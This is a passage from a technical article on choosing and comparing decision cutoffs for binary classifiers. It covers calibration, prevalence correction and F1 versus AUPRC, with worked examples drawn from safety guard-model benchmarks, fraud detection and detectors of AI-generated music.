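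For a decision at 0.5, the calibration condition only requires that items scored above 0.5 are positive at least half the time and items scored below it are positive at most half the time. Classifier A fails this test because most of the comments it scores at 0.3 are toxic. Lowering its cutoff to 0.2 therefore raises its accuracy as well as its F1.

### Training data with a different prevalence

When positives are rare, developers often rebalance the training data by discarding negatives, duplicating positives, or giving each positive more weight. All three raise the scores, because the model learns as if positives were more common than they are. Scores also rise if the training data happen to come from a source with a higher share of positives. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of case-control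 studies, in which researchers choose how many patients with and without a disease to include.

The correction is easiest to write in odds, p/(1−p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is positive are the odds before looking at it, which depend only on prevalence, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the item itself. If only prevalence changes, the evidence stays the same. For a model trained at prevalence b and used at prevalence b′,

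odds in use = odds from the model × [b′/(1−b′)] / [b/(1−b)]

Elkan proved an equivalent formula in probabilities. As an example, take a model trained on balanced data and used on comments of which 10% are toxic. Here b/(1−b) is 1 and b′/(1−b′) is 1/9, so every score's odds have to be divided by 9:

| Raw score | Raw odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
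| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11 | 0.92 |

A comment with a raw score of 0.5 has a 10% chance of being toxic. Flagging the comments that are more likely toxic than not requires a cutoff of 0.9 on the raw scores. The correction doesn't affect AUC.

Leaving the raw cutoff at 0.5 is sometimes reasonable. By the cost formula, flagging everything with a probability of at least 0.1 is the right policy if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. By Elkan's theorem on rebalancing, a learning method that cuts at 0.5 will behave as if it cut at some other probability p* if the number of negatives in its training data is multiplied by p*/(1−p*). For p* = 0.1 the factor is 1/9, which turns 100 toxic and 900 harmless comments into 100 of each. Balancing the data therefore implies a choice about the relative costs of misses and false alarms, although few developers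 who do it have those costs in mind. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and choosing the cutoff explicitly.

The formula needs the prevalence in use, which may be unknown. An earlier conference paper with almost the same title, Latinne (2001), *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, introduced a procedure that estimates it from unlabelled items:

1. Start with the training prevalence as the estimate.
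2. Correct every score for the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the balanced model scores 180 of 1,000 new comments at 0.9 and the other 820 at 0.1. The successive estimates are 0.244, 0.162, 0.132 and 0.117, eventually settling at 0.10. Latinne reports that the procedure raised a logistic regression's classification rate by 5.8% in labelling maps from remote-sensing data, a difficult task with many classes.

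Both the formula and the procedure assume that the model's scores were calibrated for the training data and that the positives and negatives in deployment resemble those in training. If harmless comments start to look more toxic, the procedure's estimate of prevalence will rise even if the true prevalence has not.

In real training runs, the number of flags changes in the expected direction, though not always by the expected amount. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a guard model (a classifier that labels a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) for Taiwanese prompts. They trained one version on data with 7.18% unsafe prompts and another on balanced data, then tested both on 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts. The balanced version caught 128 unsafe prompts with 5 false alarms, and the other caught 125 with 1. The balanced version flagged only 7 more prompts in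 total, and it also had far fewer training examples (2,336 against 16,267), so prevalence may not be the only cause. By the formula, the change in prevalence should multiply the odds by about 13, which would normally move many items across 0.5. Few items cross if most scores are already close to 0 or 1, as they often are in guard models.

### Scores pushed towards the middle or the ends

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a different resample of the data. Suppose 10% of comments in the data are toxic, and one comment has a 60% chance of being toxic. If 70 of 100 trees detect the pattern that makes it suspicious and output 0.6, while the other 30 miss it and output the base rate of 0.1, the average is 0.45. A cutoff of 0.5 leaves the comment unflagged, even though it is more likely toxic than not. Averaging pulls high scores down because the average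 can be near 1 only if nearly all the trees output high scores. This effect probably contributes to the large gains from tuning that *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* found for random forests.

Other methods, such as naive Bayes, push scores towards 0 and 1. Naive Bayes does this because it treats each feature as independent evidence. Suppose three words nearly always occur together, and each alone multiplies the odds of toxicity by 10. Together they should still multiply the odds by about 10, but naive Bayes multiplies them by 1,000. At 10% prevalence, that turns a probability of 0.53 into a score of 0.99. Elkan notes that such classifiers still tend to rank items correctly, and advises finding a suitable cutoff by experiment.

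Guard models tend to have the same combination of good ranking and extreme scores. Most are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the score comes from the probability the model gives that word. In Chu and colleagues' method, the score is the probability of the first word if that word is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe".

These scores cluster near 0 and 1 even for borderline items. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, had annotators label prompts and responses, and marked an item "sensitive" if there was no clear majority for safe or unsafe. The three models they examined often scored these items close to 0 or 1, though one would expect scores in the middle. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. Several guards' scores jumped from low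 to almost certainly unsafe when a short suspicious fragment appeared.

When a guard's scores crowd near 0 and 1, cutoffs anywhere in the middle of the scale give almost the same decisions, so the best cutoff may be 0.01 or 0.001. The prevalence correction also hardly changes these scores. For example, dividing the odds by 9 turns 0.999 into 0.991. If a guard is overconfident, correcting its scores requires labelled examples that show how often items with each score are unsafe.

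A 0.5 cutoff has no natural meaning for some guards. Tasawong and colleagues note that commercial services often return categories such as low, medium and high, or whole numbers from 0 to 7. The Qwen3Guard models use three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Users can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which is equivalent to choosing between two cutoffs. On the Taiwanese prompts, Chu and colleagues found that strict mode gave a higher F1 but tripled the false positive rate, to 0.039.

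### High AUPRC with a very low F1

*SEA-SafeguardBench* contains 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Tasawong and colleagues varied the cutoff for three models. For the two trained specifically as guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a cutoff of around 0.1 and fell as the cutoff rose. Many unsafe items must therefore have scored between 0.1 and 0.5. For Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model, F1 barely changed with the cutoff.

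One part of the benchmark consists of prompts that native speakers wrote about their own culture, about half of them unsafe. The English versions gave these results, averaged over seven countries:

| Model | AUPRC | F1 | False positive rate | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.958 | 0.225 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| LionGuard-2 | 0.958 | 0.891 | 0.050 | 0.84 |
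| OpenAI Moderation | 0.953 | 0.540 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| LakeraGuard | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.019 | 0.75 |

(The last column is approximate. It comes from solving the F1 formula for the true positive rate at 50% prevalence.)

ShieldGemma 2B and LionGuard-2 have the same AUPRC, but LionGuard-2 has four times the F1. LakeraGuard has the lowest AUPRC in the table and the second-highest F1. ShieldGemma 2B's F1 is low because it flagged only about 13% of the unsafe prompts and almost none of the safe ones. Its F1 is below the 0.667 that flagging every prompt would give on balanced data. Since its AUPRC is 0.958, the cutoff must have been much too high for its scores.

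AUPRC also puts a lower limit on the model's best F1. Suppose that no cutoff gave it an F1 above some value F. Solving the F1 formula for precision shows that its precision at recall r could then be at most Fr/(2r − F), or 1 at low recall, where the formula sets no tighter limit. The area under this ceiling is the highest AUPRC the model could have. For F = 0.84, that area is 0.954. ShieldGemma 2B has an AUPRC of 0.958, so its best F1 must be above 0.84, which is nearly four times the reported value and about level with LakeraGuard's 0.850. The argument also holds for averages over countries, with a separate cutoff for each country. The gap in the table therefore comes mostly from the cutoffs. This doesn't show which model is better, because LakeraGuard's own best F1 may be higher than 0.850.

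The appendix columns headed "AUC" contain AUPRC, according to the text before the tables. The difference matters most where harmful items are rare. For example, ShieldGemma 2B has an "AUC" of 5.6 out of 100 on English prompts about Myanmar, in another part of the benchmark. If this were the area under the ROC curve, the model would be ranking prompts almost perfectly in reverse. As AUPRC, it is about what random scores would give if one prompt in eighteen were harmful.

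### The case for keeping 0.5

Lek and colleagues compared their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others on six datasets, using AUPRC and F1 at a cutoff of 0.5. The table shows some of the averages and the results on one dataset, ToxicChat, which contains real prompts to a chatbot.

| Model | AUPRC, average | F1, average | AUPRC, ToxicChat | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9406 | 0.8275 | 0.898 | 0.689 |
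| WildGuard 7B | 0.9273 | 0.8483 | 0.838 | 0.706 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.9266 | 0.8491 | 0.845 | 0.776 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.9058 | 0.8323 | 0.820 | 0.768 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.8768 | 0.7457 | 0.800 | 0.683 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.7725 | 0.3528 | 0.597 | 0.170 |

Of the thirteen models, Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest AUPRC and LLaDA-Guard has the highest F1, although LLaDA-Guard's 0.0008 lead over WildGuard is far too small to be meaningful. LLaDA-Guard's F1 lead over Qwen3Guard comes mostly from two datasets, ToxicChat (0.087) and OpenAI Moderation (0.067). Qwen3Guard has the higher F1 on XSTest and BeaverTails.

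On ToxicChat, the cutoff explains at least part of the gap. By the same ceiling argument as before, an AUPRC of 0.898 means that some cutoff would give Qwen3Guard an F1 above 0.75, at least 0.06 more than it got. It probably scored lower because it flagged too many prompts. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, and unsafe prompts are rare in ToxicChat (Chu and colleagues describe the 7.18% rate in their own data as comparable). On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about 20% and LLaDA-Guard 12%. We would need the best F1 of both models to know which would do better at well-chosen cutoffs.

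Lek and colleagues give two reasons for using 0.5 throughout. Tuning a cutoff requires knowing the share of unsafe items, which is often unknown in real use. The models were also trained on mixtures of datasets with many different shares, so there is no obvious single share to correct for.

The first reason is true, but it doesn't make 0.5 neutral. LLaDA-Guard hides words of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. Its score is the unsafe log-likelihood minus the safe one, and it flags the text if the score is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 0.5. Lek and colleagues state that this rule assumes equal shares of safe and unsafe items, and they trained the model on equal numbers of both. If its likelihoods were exact, then at 7% prevalence the rule would flag every prompt with at least a 7% chance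 of being unsafe. That may be sensible for a guard, but it amounts to treating a miss as 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Not knowing the prevalence is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because Latinne's procedure or a small labelled sample can provide an estimate.

The second reason explains well why 0.5 suits some guards better than others, but it doesn't imply that they should all have the same cutoff. ShieldGemma 9B, for example, is well calibrated on ToxicChat, with an average gap of 0.025 between its confidence and its accuracy. On SafeRLHF, where Lek and colleagues kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response, the gap is 0.209. Its AUPRC is higher on SafeRLHF than on ToxicChat (0.884 against 0.800), but its F1 at 0.5 is lower (0.627 against 0.683).

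A shared cutoff of 0.5 is still a fair test of a product as shipped. A user who blocks whatever a guard labels unsafe will get the decisions that Lek and colleagues measured, so for that user LLaDA-Guard's higher F1 is an advantage over Qwen3Guard. The test doesn't measure how well each model could perform if the user chose the cutoff. Lek and colleagues suggest that LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes from "a more usable safety score", and their calibration results support this. Its average calibration gap is 0.088, the smallest of the thirteen, against 0.138 for Qwen3Guard 8B.

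An experiment with a single set of weights separates the two effects more clearly. Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly, as other guards do. On BeaverTails, switching from direct prediction to the reconstruction score raised AUPRC by only 0.019, from 0.910 to 0.929, but raised F1 at the 0.5 cutoff by 0.088. Since the ranking improved only a little, most of the gain in F1 probably came from scores falling on the right side of 0.5 more often.

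### Four checks

**Comparing the share flagged with the prevalence shows how high F1 can go.** The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged items plus the number of positives. TP can't exceed either number, so F1 is at most twice the smaller number divided by their sum. At a cutoff of 0.5, A flags 22 comments when 100 are toxic, so its F1 can't exceed 44/122 = 0.361, even if all 22 are toxic. When a paper doesn't report the number flagged, recall divided by precision gives the ratio of flagged items to positives.

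The share of items flagged doesn't have to match the share that are positive. If positives are hard to recognize, few items have a probability above one half, so even a well-placed cutoff of 0.5 will flag fewer items than there are positives. But a large mismatch, or an F1 below that of flagging everything, is a good reason to look at the scores.

**A histogram of the scores for each true class shows where the cutoff falls.** For A, it would show a large group of toxic comments at 0.3, below the default cutoff. For guard models, the horizontal axis should show log-odds, because on an ordinary axis nearly all items fall into the first and last bars. The scores also need enough decimal places, because rounding to two decimals turns both 0.0001 and 0.004 into 0.00 and loses their order.

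A **reliability plot** groups items by score and plots the share of positives in each group against the group's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The best cutoff for accuracy is the score at which the plotted line reaches 50%. For A, that is between 0.1 (8% toxic) and 0.3 (67% toxic). Groups with few items give imprecise estimates. A's top group has 22 comments, 20 of them toxic, so the 95% interval for its share of toxic comments runs from about 71% to 99%. The plot shows calibration in real use only if the data have the same prevalence of positives.

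Plotting F1 against the cutoff for every model shows where 0.5 falls on each curve. A vertical line at 0.5 would cross B's curve at its peak and A's curve well past its peak. If the scores cluster near 0, evenly spaced cutoffs such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can miss the peak, so it is better to use the observed scores as cutoffs. If the curve is still flat, as Gemma-3-it 27B's nearly is, moving the cutoff won't change that model's place in the ranking much.

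## Choosing a cutoff for each model before comparing

When a cutoff of 0.5 suits one model's scores but not another's, a fair comparison uses a separate cutoff for each model. Every cutoff should come from the same rule and the same labelled data, so that no model has an advantage. Common rules are to maximize F1, minimize the expected cost of errors, cap the false positive rate, or flag a fixed number of items for people to review.

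### Four rules applied to the same classifiers

Each cell of this table gives the toxic comments that a classifier catches, followed by its false alarms:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 80 / 32 | 65 / 35 | 95 / 200 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm | 95 / 200 | 75 / 150 | 95 / 200 |
| False positive rate of at most 4% | 80 / 32 | 65 / 35 | 0 / 0 |
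| 100 comments flagged | 72 / 28 | 65 / 35 | 45 / 55 |

A ranks first under every rule, tied with C under the cost rule. C does much better than B under the cost rule but worse under the other three.

Choosing the cutoff that maximizes F1 requires no information about costs or staffing, and it is the natural choice if the comparison will report F1. But the data then determine the balance between misses and false alarms, regardless of what anyone needs.

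Minimizing cost is the best rule when we know the cost of both kinds of error. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, Elkan's formula gives a cutoff of 1/21, or 0.048, for calibrated scores. For other scores, we can compute the total cost at each cutoff on labelled data and choose the cutoff with the lowest total. At a cutoff of 0.2, A has 20 misses and 32 false alarms, so its cost, counted in false alarms, is 20 × 20 + 32 = 432. At 0.05, it has 5 misses and 200 false alarms, and the cost falls to 5 × 20 + 200 = 300. In an insurance example from the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, the best cutoff is about 0.02.

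A cap on the false positive rate makes sense when false positives do serious harm, such as when a guard model blocks ordinary users. With 900 harmless comments, a 4% cap allows 36 false positives. Model A stays under the cap at a cutoff of 0.2, and model B at 0.5. Model C can't flag anything without exceeding the cap, because even its highest-scoring group contains 60 harmless comments.

A classifier that meets the cap on one sample may still exceed it in use, since the sample's false positive rate is only an estimate. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* describes an earlier rule that allows for this. Take m negative items that played no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and flag only items that score above the k-th. To keep the true false positive rate at or below α with probability at least 1−δ, choose the smallest k for which

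Σ (from j = k to m) C(m, j) (1−α)^j α^(m−j) ≤ δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of m. For 900 negatives, a 4% cap and δ = 0.05, this allows 26 false alarms instead of 36, so both A's cutoff and B's would fail. With fewer than 74 negatives, no value of k satisfies the condition.

Flagging a fixed number suits a team of moderators who can read, say, 100 comments a day. It uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require calibration or labels. A fills the quota with the 22 comments it scores at 0.6 and 78 of the 90 it scores at 0.3, picked at random. Two thirds of that second group are toxic, so A catches about 20 + 52 = 72 toxic comments. Which model catches more can depend on the size of the quota. B catches more than C with quotas up to about 207 comments, but with a quota of 300, C catches 95 and B catches 77. A drawback of the rule is that the team still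 sees only 100 comments a day if the number of toxic ones doubles overnight.

Software and papers often tune cutoffs for other metrics. By default, scikit-learn tunes for balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of negatives left unflagged). *hERG-toxicity prediction using traditional machine learning and advanced deep learning techniques*, which predicts whether molecules could harm the heart, also used balanced accuracy, choosing a cutoff for each model on validation data "to make the comparison fair". Balanced accuracy ignores prevalence, so when positives are rare, tuning for it can produce a cutoff that is poor for F1. At 1% prevalence, C's balanced accuracy is highest at a cutoff of 0.3, where its F1 is 0.079, compared with 0.123 at a cutoff of 0.7.

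### Why the best cutoff for F1 is half the best F1

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, we can derive where the cutoff with the highest F1 must lie. Suppose the classifier has already flagged some items, and we consider flagging m more, each with a probability p of being positive.

1. The number of true positives rises by pm on average, so the numerator of F1, 2TP, rises by 2pm.
2. The denominator is the number of flagged items plus the number of positives, so it rises by m.
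3. Adding 2pm to the top of a fraction and m to the bottom raises the fraction exactly when 2pm/m, which is 2p, is larger than the fraction was before.
4. Flagging the extra items therefore raises F1 if p is more than half the current F1, and lowers it if p is less than half.

At the best cutoff, no change can raise F1, so every flagged item must have a probability of at least half the best F1, and every unflagged item a probability of at most that. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this cutoff can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. Lipton and colleagues proved the rule in 2014, along with a version for uncalibrated scores that compares TP/(TP + FP + FN), computed at the best cutoff, with the odds that an item with a given score is positive.

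The rule works for classifier A after recalibration, when its four groups have scores of 0.91, 0.67, 0.08 and 0.007. Flagging only the top group gives an F1 of 0.328. The second group's score of 0.67 is well above half of that (0.164), so A should flag it too, which raises F1 to 0.755. The third group's score of 0.08 is far below half of the new F1 (0.377), so A should flag only the first two groups. Any cutoff between 0.08 and 0.67 gives the same decisions.

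The rule fails on A's original scores. A cutoff of 0.377 would miss all the comments scored at 0.3 and leave F1 at 0.328. Even with calibrated scores, the rule can't replace a search over cutoffs, because the best F1 is unknown until we have searched. The rule is more useful as a check after the search. If a model's best F1 is 0.6 and only cutoffs near 0.02 achieve it, the scores aren't calibrated.

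A model doesn't need calibrated scores to reach the best F1. Ye, Chai and colleagues proved in *Optimizing F-Measures* (2012) that if scores rank items in the same order as their true probabilities, some cutoff on those scores gives the highest F1 any classifier could reach. Real models rank items less accurately. For them, Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet showed in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (2015) that training several versions with different error penalties and keeping the one with the best F1 can work better than moving one model's cutoff.

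### Two odd consequences

The cutoff depends on the best F1, which depends on all the items together, so the decision about one comment can depend on what other people wrote. Suppose a keyword filter first removes the 112 comments that recalibrated A would score at 0.91 or 0.67. Of the 888 that remain, 20 are toxic. Flagging the 183 comments scored at 0.08 now gives the best F1, 0.148, with 15 toxic comments caught and 168 false alarms. The cutoff is half of that, 0.074, so a comment with a probability of 0.08 is flagged in this batch but not in the full set.

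Lipton and colleagues give a starker example with an item whose probability is 0.1. If that is the highest probability in its batch, the item is flagged. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cutoff is 1/3, so the item isn't flagged. A cutoff based on error costs doesn't depend on the other items in the batch, which is a good reason to prefer one when the decisions affect people.

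The other oddity, which underlies the F1 floor, is that an uninformative classifier should flag every item to maximize F1. Its calibrated score for every item is the prevalence π. The cutoff is half the floor, or π/(1+π), which is always below π, so every item passes. More generally, the less informative a model is about a rare class, the more items it should flag.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen with real data. They built a system to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms and gave each term the cutoff with its highest F1. The system then attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. To save computation, they had compressed the word counts, which can erase the signal of very rare words. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.00047, at a cutoff of 0.00023. A classifier for platypus articles alone would look useless with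 that F1, but the score is easy to miss in an average over thousands of terms.

### Choosing on validation data and testing once

The cutoff is part of the classifier, so its choice needs the same protection against overfitting as the rest of the training. A safe procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled items into training, validation and test sets. Keep related items together, such as all the comments by one user.
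2. Fit every model on the training set.
3. Score the validation set with each model, apply the chosen rule at every observed score, and keep the best cutoff.
4. Freeze the cutoffs.
5. Score the test set once, and report the results at the frozen cutoffs.

Choosing the cutoff on the test set inflates F1, because the chosen cutoff partly fits chance patterns in that set. Suppose a classifier gives random scores to 10 comments, 2 of them toxic. The highest expected F1 for a cutoff chosen in advance is 0.333, which comes from flagging everything. The 2 toxic comments can occupy 45 equally likely pairs of places in the ranking. If we use the labels to choose the best cutoff for each pair, F1 averages 0.505, an increase of 0.17. The inflation shrinks as the test set grows, but not necessarily equally for all models, so it can also distort a comparison.

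With a small dataset, a three-way split leaves little data for each part. Five-fold cross-validation, scikit-learn's default, sets less data aside. The model is fitted on four fifths of the data and cutoffs are tried on the remaining fifth, and this is repeated for each fifth. The scikit-learn guide says never to fit a model and tune its cutoff on the same data. A model's scores are usually more accurate for items it was trained on than for new ones, so a cutoff chosen on those scores may not suit new data. The guide also describes the usual cutoff of 0.5, which is hard-coded in the library's ordinary classifiers, as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

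Oh (2026), in *ArtifactBench*, followed this kind of procedure for four detectors of AI-generated music. For each detector, Oh chose the cutoff that caught the most AI tracks in a set of 166 tracks while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%. Oh then froze the cutoffs and used them once on a separate test set. The two strongest detectors ranked the same with these cutoffs as with a cutoff of 0.5, but the two weakest, CLAM and SpecTTTra, swapped places on balanced accuracy.

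Comparing models at a cutoff of 0.5 can hide how poorly one of them separates AI music from real music, as it does with CLAM. At that cutoff, CLAM flagged 88.9% of the AI tracks and 94.2% of the real ones. Because about three quarters of the test tracks were AI-generated, this works out to an F1 of about 0.81, but flagging every track would have given 0.86. CLAM's AUC was 0.284, so it tended to score real music higher than AI music. On the tuning data, it could meet the 5% cap only by flagging nothing, and its F1 at that cutoff was 0.

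### Too few positives

A separate validation set prevents bias, but the cutoff chosen on it can still be off by chance. *RUBRIC* (2026) notes that moving one positive item across the cutoff changes recall by about 1/n when the validation set has n positives, which is five percentage points when n is 20.

The choice of cutoff can be unstable. Classifier C, for example, has an F1 of 0.481 at a cutoff of 0.2 and 0.476 at 0.5. If two of the toxic comments that it scored at 0.3 had scored 0.05, the 0.5 cutoff would have had the higher F1. Switching to that cutoff would hardly change F1, but it would change the moderators' work, because C would flag 110 comments instead of about 295 and catch 50 toxic comments instead of about 95.

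Lipton and colleagues found that F1 is especially prone to this problem. For a classifier with random scores, the right choice is to flag everything. But if the item with the highest score happens to be positive, flagging only that item can give a higher F1 on the sample. With 1% positives, this can happen in any sample of fewer than about 9,900 items. In their simulations of a million items per run, the chosen cutoff went from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing as positives became rarer.

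Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by proving a limit on how far a classifier's measured F1 is likely to be from its long-run value. At 95% confidence, the limit applies only when the sample has more than about 38/π² items, which is 3,830 at 10% prevalence and 383,000 at 1%. These are worst-case figures, and a cutoff will usually stabilize with far fewer items. But in both results the required sample size grows with 1/π², so when positives become ten times rarer, a sample needs about ten times as many positives to give the same guarantee.

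### How much tuning changes F1

The largest recent test of cutoff tuning, Diyorbek Musayev's *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (August 2026), covers 45 tasks and 2,025 model fits. Musayev trained logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network, used validation data to choose each cutoff from values of 0.01 to 0.99, and measured F1 on separate test data.

Tuning raised F1 by 0.059 on average. Of the 180 combinations of task and model, 138 improved and 31 got worse. The median gain was only 0.026, so a minority of large gains pulls the average up. Random forests gained the most, 0.101, and the neural network the least, 0.035. (The text puts the random forests' lead over gradient boosting at "44 F1 points", but it was 4.4.)

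The gain also depended on how rare positives were:

| Positives to negatives | Prevalence, about | Average change in F1 | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1:5 | over 17% | −0.009 | 48 |
| 1:5 to 1:15 | 6% to 17% | +0.045 | 192 |
| 1:15 to 1:40 | 2.4% to 6% | +0.120 | 84 |
| 1:40 to 1:100 | 1% to 2.4% | +0.100 | 72 |
| Less than 1:100 | under 1% | +0.045 | 144 |

When positives were common, 0.5 was already close to the best cutoff, and searching for a better one mostly added noise. Musayev suggests that the gain falls again when positives make up less than 1% of the data because the validation set then contains too few of them to locate the best cutoff. This explanation fits the theory, but the study didn't test it directly.

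The pattern needs confirmation on real data. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, and the other 15 come from three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. No real task has positives rarer than 1:21, so the last two rows of the table contain only synthetic tasks. The peak is based on seven tasks, only one of which is real.

There is earlier evidence from real data, at least for random forests. *GHOST* (Esposito, Landrum and colleagues, 2021) tested two automatic ways of choosing a cutoff, without retraining the models, on 138 public datasets from drug discovery. Both significantly improved random forests, and the more general method improved most of the four kinds of classifier it was tried with. The code in *A Ternary GHOST* (Landrum, 2021) shows that GHOST maximizes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, so these gains aren't directly comparable with Musayev's.

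In 540 test runs, Musayev found no useful link between calibration error and the gain in F1 from tuning the cutoff (correlation −0.087). The neural network had by far the largest calibration error, 0.086 against 0.012 to 0.027 for the other models, but gained the least.

The half-of-best-F1 rule makes this less surprising. Even a perfectly calibrated model can gain from tuning, because if its best F1 is 0.6, its cutoff should be 0.3 rather than 0.5. Conversely, a model whose scores are all close to 0 or 1 can be badly calibrated and gain almost nothing, because few items cross the cutoff when it moves. The plot of F1 against the cutoff shows how many items lie between 0.5 and the best cutoff, which an average calibration error doesn't. Musayev recommends always tuning, since a search over cutoffs needs no retraining. That seems right except where positives are common or the validation set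 is very small.

### Splitting a gap between cutoff and ranking

Tuning also shows how much of an F1 gap comes from the cutoffs. Musayev's other dataset contains 284,807 credit-card payments, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. Logistic regression and a random forest had the same AUC on it, but very different F1:

| Model | AUC | F1 at 0.5 | F1 after tuning | Chosen cutoff, average | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
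| Logistic regression | 0.973 | 0.721 | 0.767 | 0.124 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.861 | 0.859 | 0.420 | 0.847 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.140 | 0.092 | | 0.093 |

Tuning each model's cutoff reduced the F1 gap from 0.140 to 0.092. About a third of the original gap therefore came from a default cutoff that was too high for logistic regression. That share is approximate, because F1 varied across the five test folds with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04.

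The other two thirds came from the ranking, even though the AUCs are equal. As with Sumpter's mammogram models, the difference lies at the left edge of the ROC plot, where the random forest is much better. With precision at 0.90 or more, the random forest could find 81.9% of the frauds, while logistic regression could find 34.2%. Reporting only AUC would make these models look equal, and reporting F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 would overstate the difference.

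The random forest's chosen cutoffs varied a lot between folds (mean 0.420, standard deviation 0.126), but its F1 stayed almost the same, so its F1 curve must be fairly flat between about 0.3 and 0.5. Retraining can move the best cutoff much further. When Musayev trained gradient boosting with SMOTE, which adds artificial positives and so raises the scores, the best cutoff averaged 0.984.

### Cutoffs on new data

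A cutoff that works on test data from the source it was set on can fail on data from another source. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) measured this with seven models that read both images and text. Each model labelled inputs as safe or unsafe, and its score was the probability it gave to the "unsafe" label. Weng and colleagues set the cutoffs to give a false positive rate of 5% on the training part of one benchmark, UnsafeBench. The average rate was between 5.4% and 6.0% on the test part of that benchmark, depending on how they had chosen the prompt, and between 16.2% and 17.4% on a different benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench.

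Calibration didn't solve the problem. Weng and colleagues fitted corrections to the scores on UnsafeBench and chose new cutoffs for the same target of 5% false positives, but the false positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench were 17.4% and 19.5%. Scores calibrated on one dataset may not match observed frequencies on another.

Rewording the prompt can also change scores. Weng and colleagues asked each model the same question in 15 ways. For a typical input, the standard deviation of the score across the 15 versions was 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. A cutoff therefore applies only to the exact prompt it was chosen for, and anyone who edits the prompt should choose the cutoff again.

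Models are also hard to compare when their cutoffs are frozen and their false positive rates drift by different amounts on new data. On HoliSafe-Bench, averaging the scores from all 15 prompts caught 40.7% of unsafe inputs with a false positive rate of 17.4%. The best single prompt for the 5% target caught 35.6% with a false positive rate of 16.2%, so neither was better on both measures. Weng and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal false positive rates on the new data. The average caught more at rates of 5% and 10%, and the single prompt caught more at 1%.

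Even within one test set, an acceptable overall rate can hide a failure on part of the data. In Oh's test, a music detector from the streaming company Deezer had a false positive rate of 7.2%, not far above the target of 5%, but the rate was 2.0% for real music from one archive and 21.1% for real tracks collected from the web. The same can happen across groups of people.

A change in the mix of items can ruin a cutoff, even if each item's probability of being positive stays the same. Ye and colleagues trained a model on balanced, easily separated data, where the best possible F1 is about 0.98, so the cutoff should be near 0.49 by the half-of-best-F1 rule. They then tested the model on items that all had a true probability below 0.5. Very few could reach the cutoff, and F1 was 11%. Using the probabilities in the new batch to choose which items to flag raised F1 to 36%, without any new labels.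 This worked because the model's probabilities were still accurate. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that safety classifiers' probabilities can't be relied on to stay accurate on a new benchmark.

A small labelled sample from the new setting is a more dependable check. If a cutoff has a false positive rate of 5%, 300 safe items should produce about 15 false alarms, and rarely more than 23. At a rate of 17%, they would produce about 51.

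## Choosing the metric that decides the comparison

Giving each model a suitable cutoff removes some disagreements between AUC and F1, but not those caused by crossing ROC curves. Crossings are common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison in which one classifier dominated all the others on only one of ten datasets. When curves cross, each model is better for some purposes, so we need a metric that fits the decision the classifier will be used for.

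### Metrics and the decisions they suit

| Metric | Decision it suits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Ranking items when the number to flag is unknown | 0.939 | 0.831 | 0.888 |
| AUPRC | Working down a list from the top | 0.664 | 0.481 | 0.377 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of at most 4% | Keeping to a fixed limit on false alarms | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 |
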